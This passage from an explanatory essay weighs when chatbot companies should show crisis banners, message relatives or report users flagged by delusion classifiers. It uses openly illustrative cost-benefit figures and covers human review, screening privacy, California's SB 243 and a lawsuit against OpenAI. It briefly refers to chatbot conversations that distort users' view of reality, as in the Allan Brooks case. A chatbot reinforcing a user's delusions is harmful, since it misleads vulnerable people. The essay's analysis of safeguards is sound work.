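*B* is the average harm that a response prevents, which is less than the whole harm of a missed case if the response may fail. Suppose a crisis is 10,000 times as bad as seeing an unnecessary banner. If a banner prevents one crisis in 100, its *B* is 100 and its *C* is 1, so the company should show it to anyone with more than a 1% chance of being a true case. Now suppose a message to a relative prevents one crisis in ten but does 500 times as much harm as a banner when the person was flagged by mistake. Its *B* is 1,000 and its *C* is 500, so *p* has to exceed 33%.

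These numbers are invented, and nobody has published a trial that would supply real ones for delusion. They still show why a single cutoff won't work for both responses. The next table uses the earlier example of a service with a million users, 1,000 of whom are drifting toward delusion, and groups the users by classifier score.

| Classifier score | True cases | Harmless users | Chance of a true case | Banner (needs 1%) | Message to a relative (needs 33%) |
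| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Very high | 300 | 100 | 75% | Yes | Yes |
| High | 300 | 899 | 25% | Yes | No |
| Moderate | 300 | 8,991 | 3.2% | Yes | No |
| Low | 100 | 989,010 | 0.01% | No | No |

If the company used the same cutoff for showing a banner and messaging relatives, a "moderate" cutoff would lead it to message the relatives of 9,990 people whose conversations were harmless, while a "very high" cutoff would lead it to withhold a nearly harmless banner from 600 people who might benefit.

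The company also has to apply the rule to each group separately. The very high and high groups together contain 600 true cases and 999 harmless users, a precision of 38%. That seems to be enough for a message to a relative, but in the high group alone, three in four people are harmless.

Human review can change whether a message is justified for that group. If reviewers are right 85% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's, they will confirm 255 of the 300 true cases and wrongly confirm about 135 of the 899 harmless users. About 65% of the people they confirm will be true cases, which is high enough to justify a message. In the moderate group, the same reviewers would confirm 255 true cases and about 1,350 harmless users. Only 16% of the people they confirm would be true cases, so a single review wouldn't justify contacting anyone's family.

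Reviewing chats also takes away some of the users' privacy. In the high group, the messages would have a net benefit of about 187,500 units, or 156 for each of the 1,199 people whose chats someone read. If losing that privacy is worse for a person than seeing 156 unnecessary banners, the company shouldn't read the chats without permission. Consent reduces the loss, which is the best argument for copying Trusted Contact's opt-in.

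The formula treats each decision separately, so it leaves out some effects of repetition. A novelist who sees the same banner every evening will stop reading it and may miss it when it matters. The rule also doesn't account for the benefit of acting early. A banner in the third week of a delusion, when the company is less certain, may do more good than a message to a relative in the eighth.

### Screening everyone

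People in the middle of a delusion rarely ask the company for help, and Allan Brooks got little help when he asked. Users also tend to approve of conversations that distort their view of reality. Adler ran OpenAI's own tools on Brooks's chats, and the tools flagged them. Having such tools and not using them is hard to defend. OpenAI already scans conversations for violence and other violations, so an automatic search for drift need not expose conversations to anyone new.

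The privacy objection is that screening affects everyone, including the great majority who will never be flagged. People tell chatbots things they wouldn't tell a doctor, partly because they think nobody is listening. They also can't fully opt out, because turning off memory and personalisation does not disable the safety features that use limited context from earlier conversations, according to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*. A system that stores signs of mental illness would be useful to an abusive government or to the other side in a custody dispute, whatever the company built it for.

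Even a tiny harm to each user matters when everyone is screened. In the example, showing the banner to all 10,890 people with a moderate score or higher would produce 90,000 units of benefit and 9,990 of harm, a net benefit of about 80,000, or 0.08 for each of the million users screened. If knowing about the screening bothered the average user even a tenth as much as one unnecessary banner, the programme would do more harm than good.

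How much screening would bother users probably depends on what they expect a flag to lead to. Few people would censor themselves to avoid a list of helplines, but many might if they thought a stranger would read their messages. The case is therefore strongest for automatic screening that leads only to careful replies and banners, unless the user has agreed to human review or messages to relatives.

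Threats to other people are different because the possible victim hasn't consented to the risk. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* makes a similar distinction. The company may report an imminent threat to others but, to respect users' privacy, does not refer self-harm cases to the police.

### What the law requires

California's Senate Bill 243, which took effect in January 2026, regulates companion chatbots, meaning systems that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over many interactions. It excludes bots that businesses use only for customer service, but it is less clear whether it covers general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT or Claude. Operators must have a protocol to stop their chatbots from producing content about suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express such thoughts to a crisis service, which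 is roughly what Anthropic's banner does.

From July 2027, operators must also send California's Office of Suicide Prevention an annual report that gives the number of crisis referrals they made in the previous year and describes their protocols for detecting and responding to suicidal ideation. The reports can't contain personal information about users. The law as enacted doesn't require companies to detect delusion or dependence, link a user's conversations, or notify relatives or the police. If an operator knows a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human.

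The number of referrals will be hard to interpret. A company could double it by lowering its classifier's cutoff, even if no more users were suicidal, and one person who saw 50 banners could count 50 times. The figures would be much more useful if companies also reported how many people received a referral and what share of a checked sample needed one.

British Columbia's lawsuit could create a broader duty. The province and a local school board sued OpenAI in September 2026 under California law, which has recognised since 1976 that psychotherapists may have a duty to protect people their patients threaten. No court has yet applied a duty to warn to an AI company, according to *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Parminder Kumar Sharma, 2026).

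If courts accept such a duty, companies will probably report more people. Suppose that a correct report to the police prevents 10,000 units of harm and a false one does 5,000 units of harm to a harmless person. Under the rule, the company should report anyone whose chance of being a true threat is above 33%. If the company also expects each correct report to save it 10,000 units in damages, its threshold falls to 20%, and up to four in five of the people just above that threshold would be harmless. A penalty for false reports would raise the threshold again, but the people harmed by those reports may never learn why the police came.
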